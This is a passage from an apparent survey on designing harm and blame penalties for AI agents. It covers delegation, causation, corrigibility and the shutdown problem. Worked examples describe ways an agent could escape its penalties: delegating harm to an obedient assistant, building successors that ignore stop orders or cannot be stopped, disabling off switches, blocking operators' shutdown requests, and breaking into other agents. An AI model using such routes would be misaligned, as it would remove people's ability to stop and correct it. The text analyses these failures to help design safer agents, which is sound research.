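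Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no decision procedure in which everyone can see the earlier steps has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, however the decision unfolds, at some point one agent has the power to guarantee either answer. A dean who can decide a question herself but passes it to a committee has this power, so she is responsible for whatever the committee decides. The theorem does not hold for decisions with three possible outcomes, because one agent might be able to prevent any single outcome without being able to guarantee one. For the missiles, closing the gap would mean giving one person the power to guarantee a launch, which the two keys are there to prevent.

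## When the outcome depends on another agent's choice

Suppose the agent in the customer-records case asks a second agent to wipe the records instead of wiping them itself. The second agent wipes them with probability 0.5 if asked and 0.2 if not. The owner's utilities are unchanged, and the default is not to ask.

Asking raises the probability of the loss from 0.2 to 0.5, so the outcome-based blame for asking is 0.3. The expected harm is the probability that the second agent wipes the records after a request but would have left them alone without one. The figures 0.5 and 0.2 do not determine the expected harm, because they fit many different populations of second agents. The table shows three populations of 100 agents. A request "puts off" an agent that would have wiped the records unasked but refuses when asked, perhaps because it suspects a trap.

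| The second agent wipes the records | Requests put off nobody | Independent choices | Requests put off everyone who would have acted unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| with or without a request | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| only after a request | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| only without a request | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| never | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Outcome-based blame for asking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected harm of asking | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

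The harm is between 0.3 and 0.5. Harm minus benefit equals the rise in probability, which is 0.3, and the benefit cannot be negative, so the harm is at least 0.3. The upper limit is 0.5 because the second agent wipes the records after only half of all requests.

The two penalties can therefore lead to different choices. Suppose the client pays the first agent 3.5 for making the request, and the penalty has a weight of 10. A blame-averse agent scores 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 and asks. A harm-averse agent also asks if requests deter nobody, but if the choices are independent, it scores 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 and does not ask. An agent that doesn't know which population it faces could use the upper bound of 0.5, and would refuse any fee below 5.

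As with the two treatments, an agent that minimises its chance of being a but-for cause makes the same choices as the blame-averse agent. With independent choices, asking causes a loss in 40 cases. Staying silent causes a loss in the 10 cases where a request would have deterred the second agent, so the difference is again 0.3.

It is not obvious that the gap between 0.3 and 0.5 should matter. Suppose the second agent is a program that draws a random number between 0 and 1, and that it comes in two versions. After a request, both wipe the records if the number is below 0.5. Without a request, the first wipes them if the number is below 0.2, and the second if it is above 0.8. Making the request does an expected harm of 0.3 with the first version and 0.5 with the second. Yet both wipe the records with probability 0.5 after a request and 0.2 without one, so someone who saw only what they did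 could not tell them apart. As with the two guns in Russian roulette, only chance determines who would have lost what.

### Which effects on other agents to leave out

Path-specific harm counts only harm that occurs through chosen causal paths. It gave the right answer about a thief with a rival because it excluded the thief's effect on the rival. If we exclude the first agent's effect on the second in the same way, the harm of asking is 0, because the request can affect the records only through the second agent's choice. This is true even if the second agent obeys every request. An agent penalized for path-specific harm would therefore refuse to wipe the records itself but tell an obedient assistant to do it.

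Richens and colleagues observe that we usually exclude a path when we do not regard what happens along it as a natural consequence of the action. A designer needs something more definite, and we can test possible rules on six cases:

- Theft: Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which stops Eve from stealing both.
- Request: an agent asks another to wipe the records, and the other does so only because of the request.
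- Sale: a shopkeeper sells a burglar a tool that he needs for a break-in. Another shop would have sold it to him.
- Repaid theft: Alice steals a dollar from Bob, and a colleague gives him a dollar out of pity.
- Mercy shot: Alice shoots Bob to save him from being tortured to death.
- Officer: an officer leaves a soldier to drown because one of two sharpshooters would kill the soldier whatever the officer did. The default is a rescue attempt.

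Most people would probably say that the first four actions do harm and the last two do not. The table compares those judgements with the harm under each rule, counting each possible loss as 1.

| Rule | Theft | Request | Sale | Repaid theft | Mercy shot | Officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely judgement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count every effect on other agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
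| Leave out every effect on other agents | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Take the larger of those two figures | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave out effects that stop another agent from acting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave out unintended effects on other agents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the largest harm for any set of paths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sale is hard because it involves both a substitute and a go-between. To count the sale as harm, we have to ignore the shopkeeper's effect on the other shop but include his effect on the burglar. A rule that leaves out only the effects that stop another agent from acting does this. But the same rule gives the wrong result for the officer, because it compares his decision to stay with a rescue in which neither sharpshooter fires. It also lets the colleague's gift cancel Alice's theft, because she caused the colleague to give it.

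The rule based on intention does best. Among these cases it fails only for the sale, because the shopkeeper wants the money and doesn't care about the break-in, so the rule leaves out his effect on the burglar. This gap is serious because an AI agent that supplies tools or information to strangers is usually in the shopkeeper's position. The rule would also excuse Alice's theft if her only purpose was to spite Eve, because she would then intend her effect on Eve.

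A rule that uses only the causal model and the utilities cannot distinguish the theft from the mercy shot, so a designer has to decide which mistakes are worst. For an agent that can delegate, the worst rule is to leave out every effect on other agents, because the agent can then avoid the penalty just by sending a message. Taking the larger of the total and the direct harm prevents this and also penalizes the theft. But an agent that follows this rule will still sell to the burglar whenever another shop is certain to.

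### Leaving the other agent's choice out of the reward

A designer can also exclude paths from the reward instead of the penalty. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) study agents that gain reward by changing something they should leave alone. A video recommender, for example, could earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and easy to cause damage by deliberately influencing it.

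Farquhar and colleagues' agent scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part of the environment developed as it would have under a default action. A recommender would get credit for suggesting videos that suit the tastes its users would have had under the default, but none for changing those tastes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control the delicate part as a means to reward.

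We can treat the second agent's choice as delicate in the same way. Suppose the client pays the first agent 10 if the records disappear. Ordinarily, asking raises the expected payment from 2 to 5. If we hold the second agent's choice fixed at what it would have been without a request, asking adds nothing to the expected payment, so even the slightest cost of asking deters the first agent, and the designer does not need a harm weight.

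This does not work if the client pays for the request itself, because that payment does not depend on what the second agent decides. The first agent then makes the request, and any loss of the records is a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still influence delicate things in this way. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning unintended influence is unlikely to do damage. A second agent is not stable if it carries out half of all such requests.

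The exclusion also removes the reward for useful delegation, such as asking a colleague to fix a bug. A designer would have to apply the exclusion selectively, and could keep a penalty on total harm for the side effects. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest combining path-specific rewards with path-specific harm.

### Whether a free choice breaks the chain

The rules above give harm done through another agent either full weight or none. English and American criminal law often gives it none. Under the autonomy doctrine, a second person's free and intentional act breaks the connection between the first person's act and the result. The legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote that for this to apply, the second person must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what she is doing, and not under pressure from the first person. Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* is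 a classic source for this view of intervening acts.

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) argues that morality contains no such rule. He compares two ways a man called Stringer might bring about Mouzone's death. In the first, Stringer shoots Mouzone, knowing that the shot will kill him with probability 0.8. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. He knows Omar well enough to predict, with the same probability, that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he doesn't.

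Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. His argument starts from the premise that people directly control only their decisions and bodily movements. When Stringer pulls the trigger, the death also depends on the gun and the bullet, but we still blame him for it because his movement caused it in roughly the way he intended and foresaw. His movement also causes the death in this way when he speaks to Omar, so if that is enough to make him fully to blame in the first case, it should be enough in the second. The argument assumes that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck, which some philosophers deny.

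One objection is that nothing can cause a free act, so Stringer did not cause the killing. Blomberg replies that this would make ordinary life hard to explain, since asking someone for directions causes them to act. An act can also have a cause without being inevitable. If Stringer had poisoned Mouzone and only Omar had the antidote, Omar would be free to save him, but the poison would still cause the death if Omar did nothing.

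Some philosophers object that Stringer is responsible only for the outcome that Omar killed someone, not for the killing itself. Blomberg thinks this distinction makes no difference to how much blame Stringer deserves. He suggests that responsibility for outcomes seems less serious because we usually speak of it when someone was careless, such as a bodyguard who fell asleep. But Stringer wanted Mouzone dead, so he was not merely careless.

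Another objection is that the link through Omar is fragile, since Omar might change his mind if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg thinks what matters is whether Stringer can foresee the result. Some people are more predictable than machines, and orders within a hierarchy are often very reliable. Nor would anyone excuse a murderer because he used an absurdly complicated contraption that relied on a fragile chain of events.

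The law does not apply the doctrine consistently. If Stringer had lied to Omar about who the murderer was, an American court could convict him of instigating the killing. A German court could convict him as "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator", even though Omar would be guilty too. Yet Blomberg knows of no legal system that would punish Stringer for telling the truth with the same intention and foresight. He allows that the reason may be practical, since a court can rarely establish what someone like Stringer foresaw, whereas a lie or an order is good evidence of it. This reason has little force for an agent's decision objective, because the agent calculates the probabilities itself before it acts.

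Blomberg's argument supports penalties that are not reduced just because the outcome depends on another agent's choice. If Mouzone would otherwise be safe, both the outcome-based blame and the expected harm are 0.8 whether Stringer shoots or speaks. The penalty is already lower when the other agent often refuses, because the outcome is then less probable, so a further discount would count that agent's freedom twice.

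However, his argument covers only results that the first person intends. He thinks someone who recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong is less than fully to blame. The formulas for harm and outcome-based blame do not include intentions, so an agent that sells a tool to a possible burglar gets the same penalty as one that hopes for the burglary, if the probabilities are equal. His argument supports full weight for requests better than for sales or truthful answers. Requests are also the least disputed case. Some of the philosophers he argues against hold that a person is responsible for another's act only if she authorised it, and an agent that gives orders to an assistant has done that.

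Counting other agents' choices in full also makes an agent vulnerable to threats. Suppose the client says that unless the agent wipes one company's records, he will wipe those of a hundred others himself. If the agent believes him and its designer penalises each loss separately, refusing carries a hundred times as much outcome-based blame as giving in, so a blame-averse agent gives in. A harm-averse agent whose reward is only the fee, and whose default is to refuse, expects no harm from refusing, so it refuses unless the fee exceeds λ. An agent known to give in will attract more threats, which is a better reason for something like the autonomy doctrine than the idea that free acts have no causes.

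### Sharing or discounting the penalty

Blomberg also rejects the idea that blame is like a pie, so that Omar's large share would leave less for Stringer. Each can be fully to blame for the same killing. The Shapley shares in the previous section do divide a fixed total, which is risky when agents can delegate.

With a fee of 6 and a penalty weight of 10, an agent that would have to wipe the records alone scores −4 and declines. Suppose instead that the job takes two agents, one to give the instruction and one to carry it out, and each earns 6. Each has a share of 1/2 and scores 6 − 5 = 1, so both take part. With outcome-based blame, each agent would bear the full penalty of 10 if it expected the other to take part, and would decline.

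Richens and colleagues instead suggest a high weight for direct harm and a lower one for harm that passes through other agents' actions. If the weights are 10 and 4, the same agent scores 6 − 10 = −4 for wiping the records itself and 6 − 4 = 2 for telling an obedient assistant to do it. It therefore delegates, and the owner still loses her records. Whenever the weights differ in this way, there is a range of rewards for which an agent will tell another agent to do something harmful that it would refuse to do itself.

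### Measuring the part that runs through other agents

A designer who still wants a discount has to measure how much of an action's effect comes through other agents' choices. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for cases where several agents act over time. Its main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends a combination of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation, and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. If the patient dies, we might find that another recommendation would have saved him, but perhaps only because the clinician would have overridden it with a better treatment.

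To measure the effect that runs through the clinician, we compare three versions of the same case, with the same background chance in each:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds to it naturally.
2. The AI makes the recommendation it actually made, and everything happens as it did.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation and its later actions stay as they were, but the clinician makes the choices she would have made in version 1.

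The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between versions 2 and 3. In the simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at cases where the patient died and another action would have raised his chance of survival by at least 0.8. The average clinician-specific effect of the AI's actions fell as the clinician's trust in the AI increased, and reached zero when she never overrode it. A path-specific measure tested for comparison could be positive even for a clinician who never overrode the AI. Even at a fairly high level of trust, close to 40% of the AI's actions had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician.

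In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) extend the method to split an action's total effect into parts. In one simulated case, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of ventilation at step 10, and the treatment fails. If the patient had received drugs to raise blood pressure instead, it would have succeeded with probability 0.82. They then calculate what would have happened if the patient had still received ventilation, but the clinician and the AI had made the later decisions they would have made after the drugs. The treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.374, so about 46% of the total effect runs through the agents' later decisions. The remaining 0.446 is due to the drugs' effect on the patient's condition.

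They divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, and the AI gets the larger share. If we expect the clinician to foresee how the drugs would affect the patient and how she herself would respond, but not what the AI would recommend next, she bears 73.5% of the blame for her choice. The AI's later recommendations account for the other 26.5%.

This allowance is reasonable for a clinician who has never worked with that version of the AI. But if the same allowance applied to a penalty in an agent's objective, the agent would have a reason to give its instructions to assistants it does not know well, because it would not be answerable for responses it could not predict.

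The split can also miss harm that a path-specific measure would detect. When Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, the total effect is 0. If we keep Alice's theft but let Eve act as she would have without it, Bob still has no clubs, so the part through Eve and the remainder are both 0. The direct harm of 1 appears only if we remove the theft and hold Eve's inaction fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues define a measure that does this, but they point out that this measure and the part through other agents do not generally sum to the total. A designer who weighted the two parts of the additive split separately would not penalise Alice.

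In another of their experiments, a language model plans deliveries in a grid world and tells two robots what to fetch and where to take it. The experimenters make one robot disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responds by sending it to the green delivery point. The method assigns all of the effect through agents to the robot and none to the planner, even though the planner told the robot to change its destination. This happens because the planner cannot affect the world directly, so changing only its instructions while holding the robot's movements fixed changes nothing else. An agent that worked entirely through others would therefore escape a penalty based on these shares, just as it does when every effect on other agents is left out.

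All of these figures also depend on an assumption about counterfactuals, because data on what the agents did fit many causal models. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values have a fixed order and, in any given circumstances, a higher draw of the random noise never gives a value lower in that order. They prove that, for any problem of the type they study, some model satisfying this assumption fits the data, so the data cannot refute it. When they deliberately used the wrong order in a simulation whose true model they knew, some estimates were badly wrong, though their results for sepsis changed little under five other orders.

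In the records example, the assumption implies that a request never deters an agent that would have wiped the records anyway. The expected harm is then 0.3, which is the lowest value consistent with the data and equals the outcome-based blame. With a fee of 3.5 and a weight of 10, the harm-averse agent now makes the request too.

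## Failing to prevent what other agents do, and the shutdown of successors

An agent can also let a bad outcome happen by doing nothing while another agent acts. Suppose an agent learns that another agent will wipe a company's customer records with probability 0.9. The first agent can lock the server, which lowers the probability of the loss to 0.1. The lock's only drawback is a fault that, in 5 cases in every 100, destroys records that would otherwise have survived.

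| What happens to the records | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|
| Lost whether or not the agent locks the server | 5 |
| Lost only if the agent does nothing | 85 |
| Lost only if the agent locks the server | 5 |
| Safe either way | 5 |

As before, the owner's utility is 1 if she keeps her records and 0 if she loses them, and the default is to do nothing. Doing nothing therefore causes no harm, while locking the server has an expected harm of 0.05. If the agent's reward includes the owner's utility, doing nothing scores 0.1 and locking scores 0.9 − 0.05λ, so the agent locks the server only if λ is below 16. If its reward consists only of fees, it gains nothing by locking and does nothing at every λ above zero.

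Doing nothing has an outcome-based blame of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and locking the server has none. An agent averse to this blame locks the server at any blame weight β above zero. If locking reduced its reward by 4 units, the agent would still lock the server at any β above 5.

The harm-averse agent's threshold depends on whose records the fault destroys. If the fault struck 5% of cases at random, the other agent would have wiped 90% of those records anyway, so the expected harm would be 0.005. The agent would intervene at any λ below 160, although the probability of loss would still be 0.1. An agent that knew only the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, would have to use the upper bound on harm, 0.1, and would do nothing once λ exceeded 8. The blame for doing nothing is 0.8 in every version.

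A designer can give the agent a duty to intervene by changing the default. If the agent is the company's own security system and the default is to lock the server, doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.85.

### When an omission counts as a cause

Halpern's definition of an actual cause has no special rule for omissions. In the trolley problem, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a single variable A for the agent's choice, which is 1 if it pulls the lever and 0 if it does not. The equation for the five deaths is

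five people die = 1 − A

so leaving the lever alone is a cause of the deaths in the same sense as pulling it is a cause of the one death on the side track. In general, an omission is a cause if the model includes an action that would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some actual facts held fixed. In the records example, doing nothing causes the loss in 85 cases and locking the server causes it in 5, so an agent that minimises its probability of being a cause also intervenes.

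Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, responsibility for an omission doesn't shrink as the number of bystanders grows. If ten agents could each have saved the records by locking the server and none did, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing that agent's choice alone would have been enough. If ten agents wiped the records together, each would have a degree of only 1/10.

When one assassin holds his fire and another kills the victim, the step-by-step NESS test wrongly considers the first assassin's restraint a cause of the death. He would also count as responsible in Beckers's version, where he wrongly believes that he is holding a flare gun and that firing it would make the victim duck for cover. He therefore thinks that holding his fire makes the death more likely. An agent with a penalty based on this test could thus bear responsibility for not taking an action that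 would have killed someone. Counterfactual NESS avoids this result but still counts the failure to lock the server as a cause, since locking it would have saved the records.

### Successors that ignore the order to stop

The difference between avoiding harm and preventing bad outcomes matters for shutdown. An agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can do more for the goal while it is running. Even if it obeys a shutdown order, it may already have built another agent that keeps pursuing the goal.

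Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the original statement of this problem. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements. Its objective should

1. make it shut down when someone presses the button
2. give it no incentive to prevent this
3. give it no incentive to cause this
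4. make it build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

They show that an objective designed to meet the second and third requirements fails the fourth. The objective makes the agent indifferent to the button by compensating it for whatever it loses when someone presses it. Let N be the utility from its normal goal and S the utility that rewards a proper shutdown. After an action a, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

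f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

The expected score is then E[N | not pressed, a] in both cases, so the agent won't give up anything to change the probability that someone presses the button.

In their example, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose N is 100 with simple software that ignores the button and 99 with software that brings the machines to a safe halt. If someone presses the button, S is −1,000 with the simple software, so the compensation is 1,100. With the safer software, S is 0 and the compensation is 99. The simple software scores 100 and the safer software scores 99 whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent chooses the simple software. It would do so however large the loss after a failed shutdown.

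A separate penalty could give the agent the reason it lacks to build safe successors, but Soares and colleagues doubt that such penalties work. An agent that would gain from a successor without a shutdown button still has an incentive to look for one that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread, and would prefer an objective that creates no such incentive. This objection applies to both harm and blame penalties. A harm penalty is somewhat less vulnerable to it, because it depends on what people lose and not on a definition of "successor", but the agent could still exploit errors in the utility function.

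Soares and colleagues also ask how far an agent should go to preserve its ability to shut down. If this took priority over everything else, the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. A finite penalty weight limits this checking. With β = 1,000, a further check that uses resources worth 1 unit is justified only if it lowers the probability of a failed shutdown by more than 0.001.

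### Building, allowing and interfering

Let the designated outcome be that some agent keeps running after its operators tell it to stop. Assume for now that the order is certain to come, that people lose 1 unit of utility if an agent ignores it, and that the default is to do nothing. An agent might face any of these choices:

- It can build a successor that would ignore the order with probability 0.3.
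- Someone else is about to build such an agent, and it can block the project.
- Someone else's agent is already running and would ignore the order with probability 0.3. It can break in and rewrite that agent's code, which lowers the probability to 0.1. In 5 cases in 100, however, the rewriting makes an agent that would have obeyed ignore the order.

| Choice | Expected harm | Outcome-based blame | Probability of being a cause |
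|---|---|---|---|
| Build the successor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Do not build it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let someone else build one | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Block the project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the other agent alone | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Break in and rewrite it | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Suppose building the successor earns 2 units of reward, blocking or breaking in loses 1, and every penalty has a weight of 10. Under any of the three penalties, the agent scores 2 − 3 = −1 for building the successor, so it doesn't build it. Only the harm-averse agent also leaves other people's agents alone. An agent averse to outcome-based blame blocks someone else's project to build a faulty agent, because it scores −1 for blocking and −3 for letting the project go ahead. If the agent is already running, it breaks in, because it scores −1 for that and −2 for leaving the agent alone. An agent that avoids being a cause also blocks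 the project and breaks in.

The harm penalty is thus a limit on the agent's own conduct, which the agent can always respect by doing nothing. The other two penalties give the agent a goal about the world, which is that no agent, whoever built it, should ignore an order. An agent with this goal has a reason to police other agents whenever it can do so easily enough. If the others have the same penalty, they have the same reason to break into this agent.

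Policing also causes harm that the blame penalty leaves out. If a break-in always reduces the utility of the other agent's owners by 0.4 units, the expected harm rises from 0.05 to 0.45, but the blame does not change, because the owners' loss is not part of the designated outcome.

A harm penalty does not prevent all policing, however. If breaking in uses no resources and the agent's reward includes the utility of the people who would suffer from a failed shutdown, leaving the other agent alone scores 0.7 and breaking in scores 0.9 − 0.05λ, before counting any loss to the owners. The agent breaks in if λ is below 4. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to warn anyone about a dangerous project. A designer could change that by making a warning to the operators the default. With that default, if a warning would lower the probability of a failed shutdown from 0.3 to 0.1, silence would have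 an expected harm of at least 0.2.

The blame also depends on how the designated outcome is worded. Suppose 20 agents are already running, and each will independently ignore the order with probability 0.3. The probability that at least one does so is above 0.999, so adding a faulty successor raises it by only about 0.0002. If the outcome is "some agent keeps running", the blame for building the successor is therefore nearly zero. If the designer penalises each agent's failure separately, the blame returns to 0.3, but the agent then has a reason to break into all 20 other agents.

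Narrowing the outcome to "an agent that this agent built, or told someone else to build, keeps running after the order" avoids both problems. Building a faulty successor then has a blame of 0.3, and leaving other people's agents alone has none. Similarly, the definitions in two recent papers on shutdown don't require an agent to control what others build. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) restates the fourth requirement as "corrigible progeny", which covers only agents that the agent itself constructs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

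*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the question further, to how an agent responds to shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It sets aside whether the agent should repair or preserve safety measures. It also drops Thornley's earlier requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown, since an agent might reasonably encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. An agent could meet this narrower standard and still build a successor that ignores every order, so successors need a separate requirement.

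### Preventing the order

So far we have assumed that the shutdown order was certain to come. If the agent can influence whether the order comes, it can avoid the designated outcome by making sure that nobody gives the order. For example, an agent that has built a faulty successor could cut off its operators' access so that they can't order a shutdown, and no agent would then be running against orders.

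Hudson illustrates this problem with an agent that must cross a grid to reach a target. The direct route passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designer penalises refusing a request, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer instead rewards accepting one, the agent goes out of its way to trigger requests. The designer could penalise the button as well, but in a larger environment nobody can list every way of blocking a request.

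Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, and rewards it as if it had refused even when it accepts. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, and the detour is worth 8. The new objective values the direct route at 10 whether or not the agent accepts, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. Taking the direct route and accepting requests then scores 10 + δ, more than any other option. The agent must also maximise only the reward for its current action, because otherwise it would have a reason to protect its future rewards. Hudson proves that this method works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, though it gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking requests when doing so does not lower its reward. In a modified version, the agent passes the same kind of goal on to any agents it creates.

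For a blame penalty, the designer could instead describe the outcome as an agent that keeps running when its operators would want it to stop. Cutting off the operators' access would then no longer reduce the penalty, but the agent would have to predict what its operators would want.

### A default that resets at every step

Harm aversion has a different problem when an agent acts over time. Richens and colleagues adapt the Bellman equation, the standard formula in reinforcement learning for the value of an action and everything that follows it. Their harm-averse version is

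Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) − λh(a, s, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the present state and s′ the next one, R is the reward for this step, V(s′) is the expected score from s′ onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. The harm at each step is

h(a, s, s′) = Σ P(ā(s) would have led to s* | a, s, s′) × max{0, R(ā(s), s, s*) − R(a, s, s′)}

where ā(s) is the default action in state s and the sum runs over every state s* that it might have produced.

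This equation compares each action with the default from the present state, using only the rewards for that step. The default never counts as harmful, so if an agent's default is to do nothing, leaving a faulty successor running does not count as further harm. Building the successor may not count as harm either, if the loss comes at a later step.

Suppose an agent can build a successor that immediately produces 2 units of reward. At the next step, the operators order the successor to stop, and with probability 0.3 it ignores them, which loses 5 units. The agent can instead stop the successor just before the order, which loses 1 unit. The discount factor γ is 1, so later steps count in full.

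At the first step, building the successor brings 2 units more than doing nothing, so it counts as harmless. At the second step, leaving the successor running is the default and also counts as harmless. Stopping it has an expected harm of 0.7, because the successor would have obeyed in 70 cases out of 100, and in each of those cases stopping it wastes 1 unit. Leaving it running scores −1.5 and stopping it scores −1 − 0.7λ, so if λ is above about 0.71, the agent builds the successor and leaves it running. An agent with no harm penalty would have stopped it.

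An agent could exploit this by building a successor to do whatever the penalty would deter the agent from doing itself. Once the successor is running, the original agent can take the default action forever and never incur any harm.

One remedy is to count an action's later effects at the time the agent acts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study a similar problem with penalties for an agent's impact on its environment. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it falls off and breaks, the baseline for measuring the agent's impact also includes the broken vase, so the penalty misses the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts at each step, one in which the agent does nothing after its action and one in which it does nothing instead of its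 action.

Under this comparison, building the successor has an expected harm of 0.9, because in 30 cases out of 100 the total is 2 − 5 = −3 instead of 0. With λ = 1, the agent no longer builds the successor. But if it discovers the fault only after building the successor, it still leaves the successor running, because stopping it still has a harm of 0.7.

Another remedy is to choose a better default. If the default is to stop any faulty successor, leaving one running has an expected harm of 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2. The designer must then foresee such situations and decide what the agent should do in each. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a car. Doing nothing at the wheel on a winding road leads to a crash, so a penalty measured against this default would not count any lesser damage, such as spilt coffee. Following the road is a better default for the car, but a default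 that works for every task is hard to define.

Nayebi's shutdown proposal also measures from the present state. Its agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with the weights chosen so that deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch take priority over the task. The score for preserving access is

−|P(switch works if the agent does nothing) − P(switch works after its action)|

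If the switch is already broken, the agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalizes repairing the switch as much as breaking a working one. Soares and colleagues, however, think a corrigible agent should tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them.

A blame penalty can also go wrong if the agent recalculates it at every step. With β = 10, the agent receives a penalty of 3 for leaving the faulty successor running, because it could have stopped it. Stopping it lowers the agent's score by 1. But if the agent builds a successor that nobody can stop, no later action makes the outcome less likely, so the later blame is zero. If the agent also counts no blame at the first step, because no shutdown order has come yet, it scores better by making the successor unstoppable. The designer can prevent this by deducting β whenever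 a successor ignores the order. The agent then has a reason both to avoid building faulty successors and to stop any it has built.

### A default fixed at the start

The designer could instead measure harm against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. Leaving a faulty successor running then counts as harmful, because the successor would not have existed without the agent. The table compares this default with the two versions that reset the default to inaction from the present state.

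| Plan | Expected reward | Harm: default resets, this step only | Harm: default resets, later effects included | Harm: default fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build and leave running | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Build and stop before the order | 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the agent with the fixed default builds the successor and stops it before the order, which is also the plan with the highest expected reward.

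However, a fixed default lets an agent take back benefits it has given. Suppose an agent saves a company's records from another agent that was certain to wipe them, and a client then offers the first agent a fee to wipe them. If the first agent had done nothing from the start, the records would already be gone, so wiping them now counts as no harm. With a default that resets, wiping them would count as a harm of 1.

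In experiments, Krakovna and colleagues found a related fault. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under several penalties that compared the world with a baseline in which the agent had never acted, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so putting it back brought the world closer to the baseline. A harm penalty would not create this incentive, because it does not penalise benefits. But it would not stop the agent from putting the vase back for a fee.

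Some penalties with the fixed baseline also led the agent to disable its off switch. These penalties counted only reductions in what the agent could still achieve, and disabling the switch does not reduce this. Penalties that counted both increases and reductions kept the agent from disabling the switch, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that such penalties can also discourage desirable changes. A harm penalty also counts only changes for the worse, so it deters an agent from disabling its switch only if the utility function includes what people lose when they can no longer stop the agent.

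Comparing the present with the world's starting state, instead of with what would have happened since, again gives the agent a reason to stop what others do. In another experiment, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the starting state was the baseline, two of the three kinds of penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be irreversible. The agent could have reached its goal just as quickly without touching the dish.

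Across all the experiments, a baseline that reset at every step and accounted for later effects was among the best choices. But the agent could not build a successor in any of these environments, and resetting the baseline causes the most trouble when it can.

A fixed default also makes the agent's penalty depend on what others would have done in its absence. If a rival would have built the same faulty successor with probability 0.9, and it would have failed in the same cases, the harm of building one and leaving it running falls from 0.9 to 0.09. With λ = 1, the agent again prefers building the successor and leaving it running to not building it. It still does better by stopping the successor before the order, but only if stopping remains possible and sacrifices little utility.

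## What people judge, and what current AI models are told and do

Under every penalty described so far, the agent calculates harm or blame from its own causal model. An agent could instead learn to avoid the blame that people assign, for example if its designers train it on people's ratings of its conduct. The blame people assign can differ widely from blame as the formulas define it.

### Who people blame for a hacked bank account

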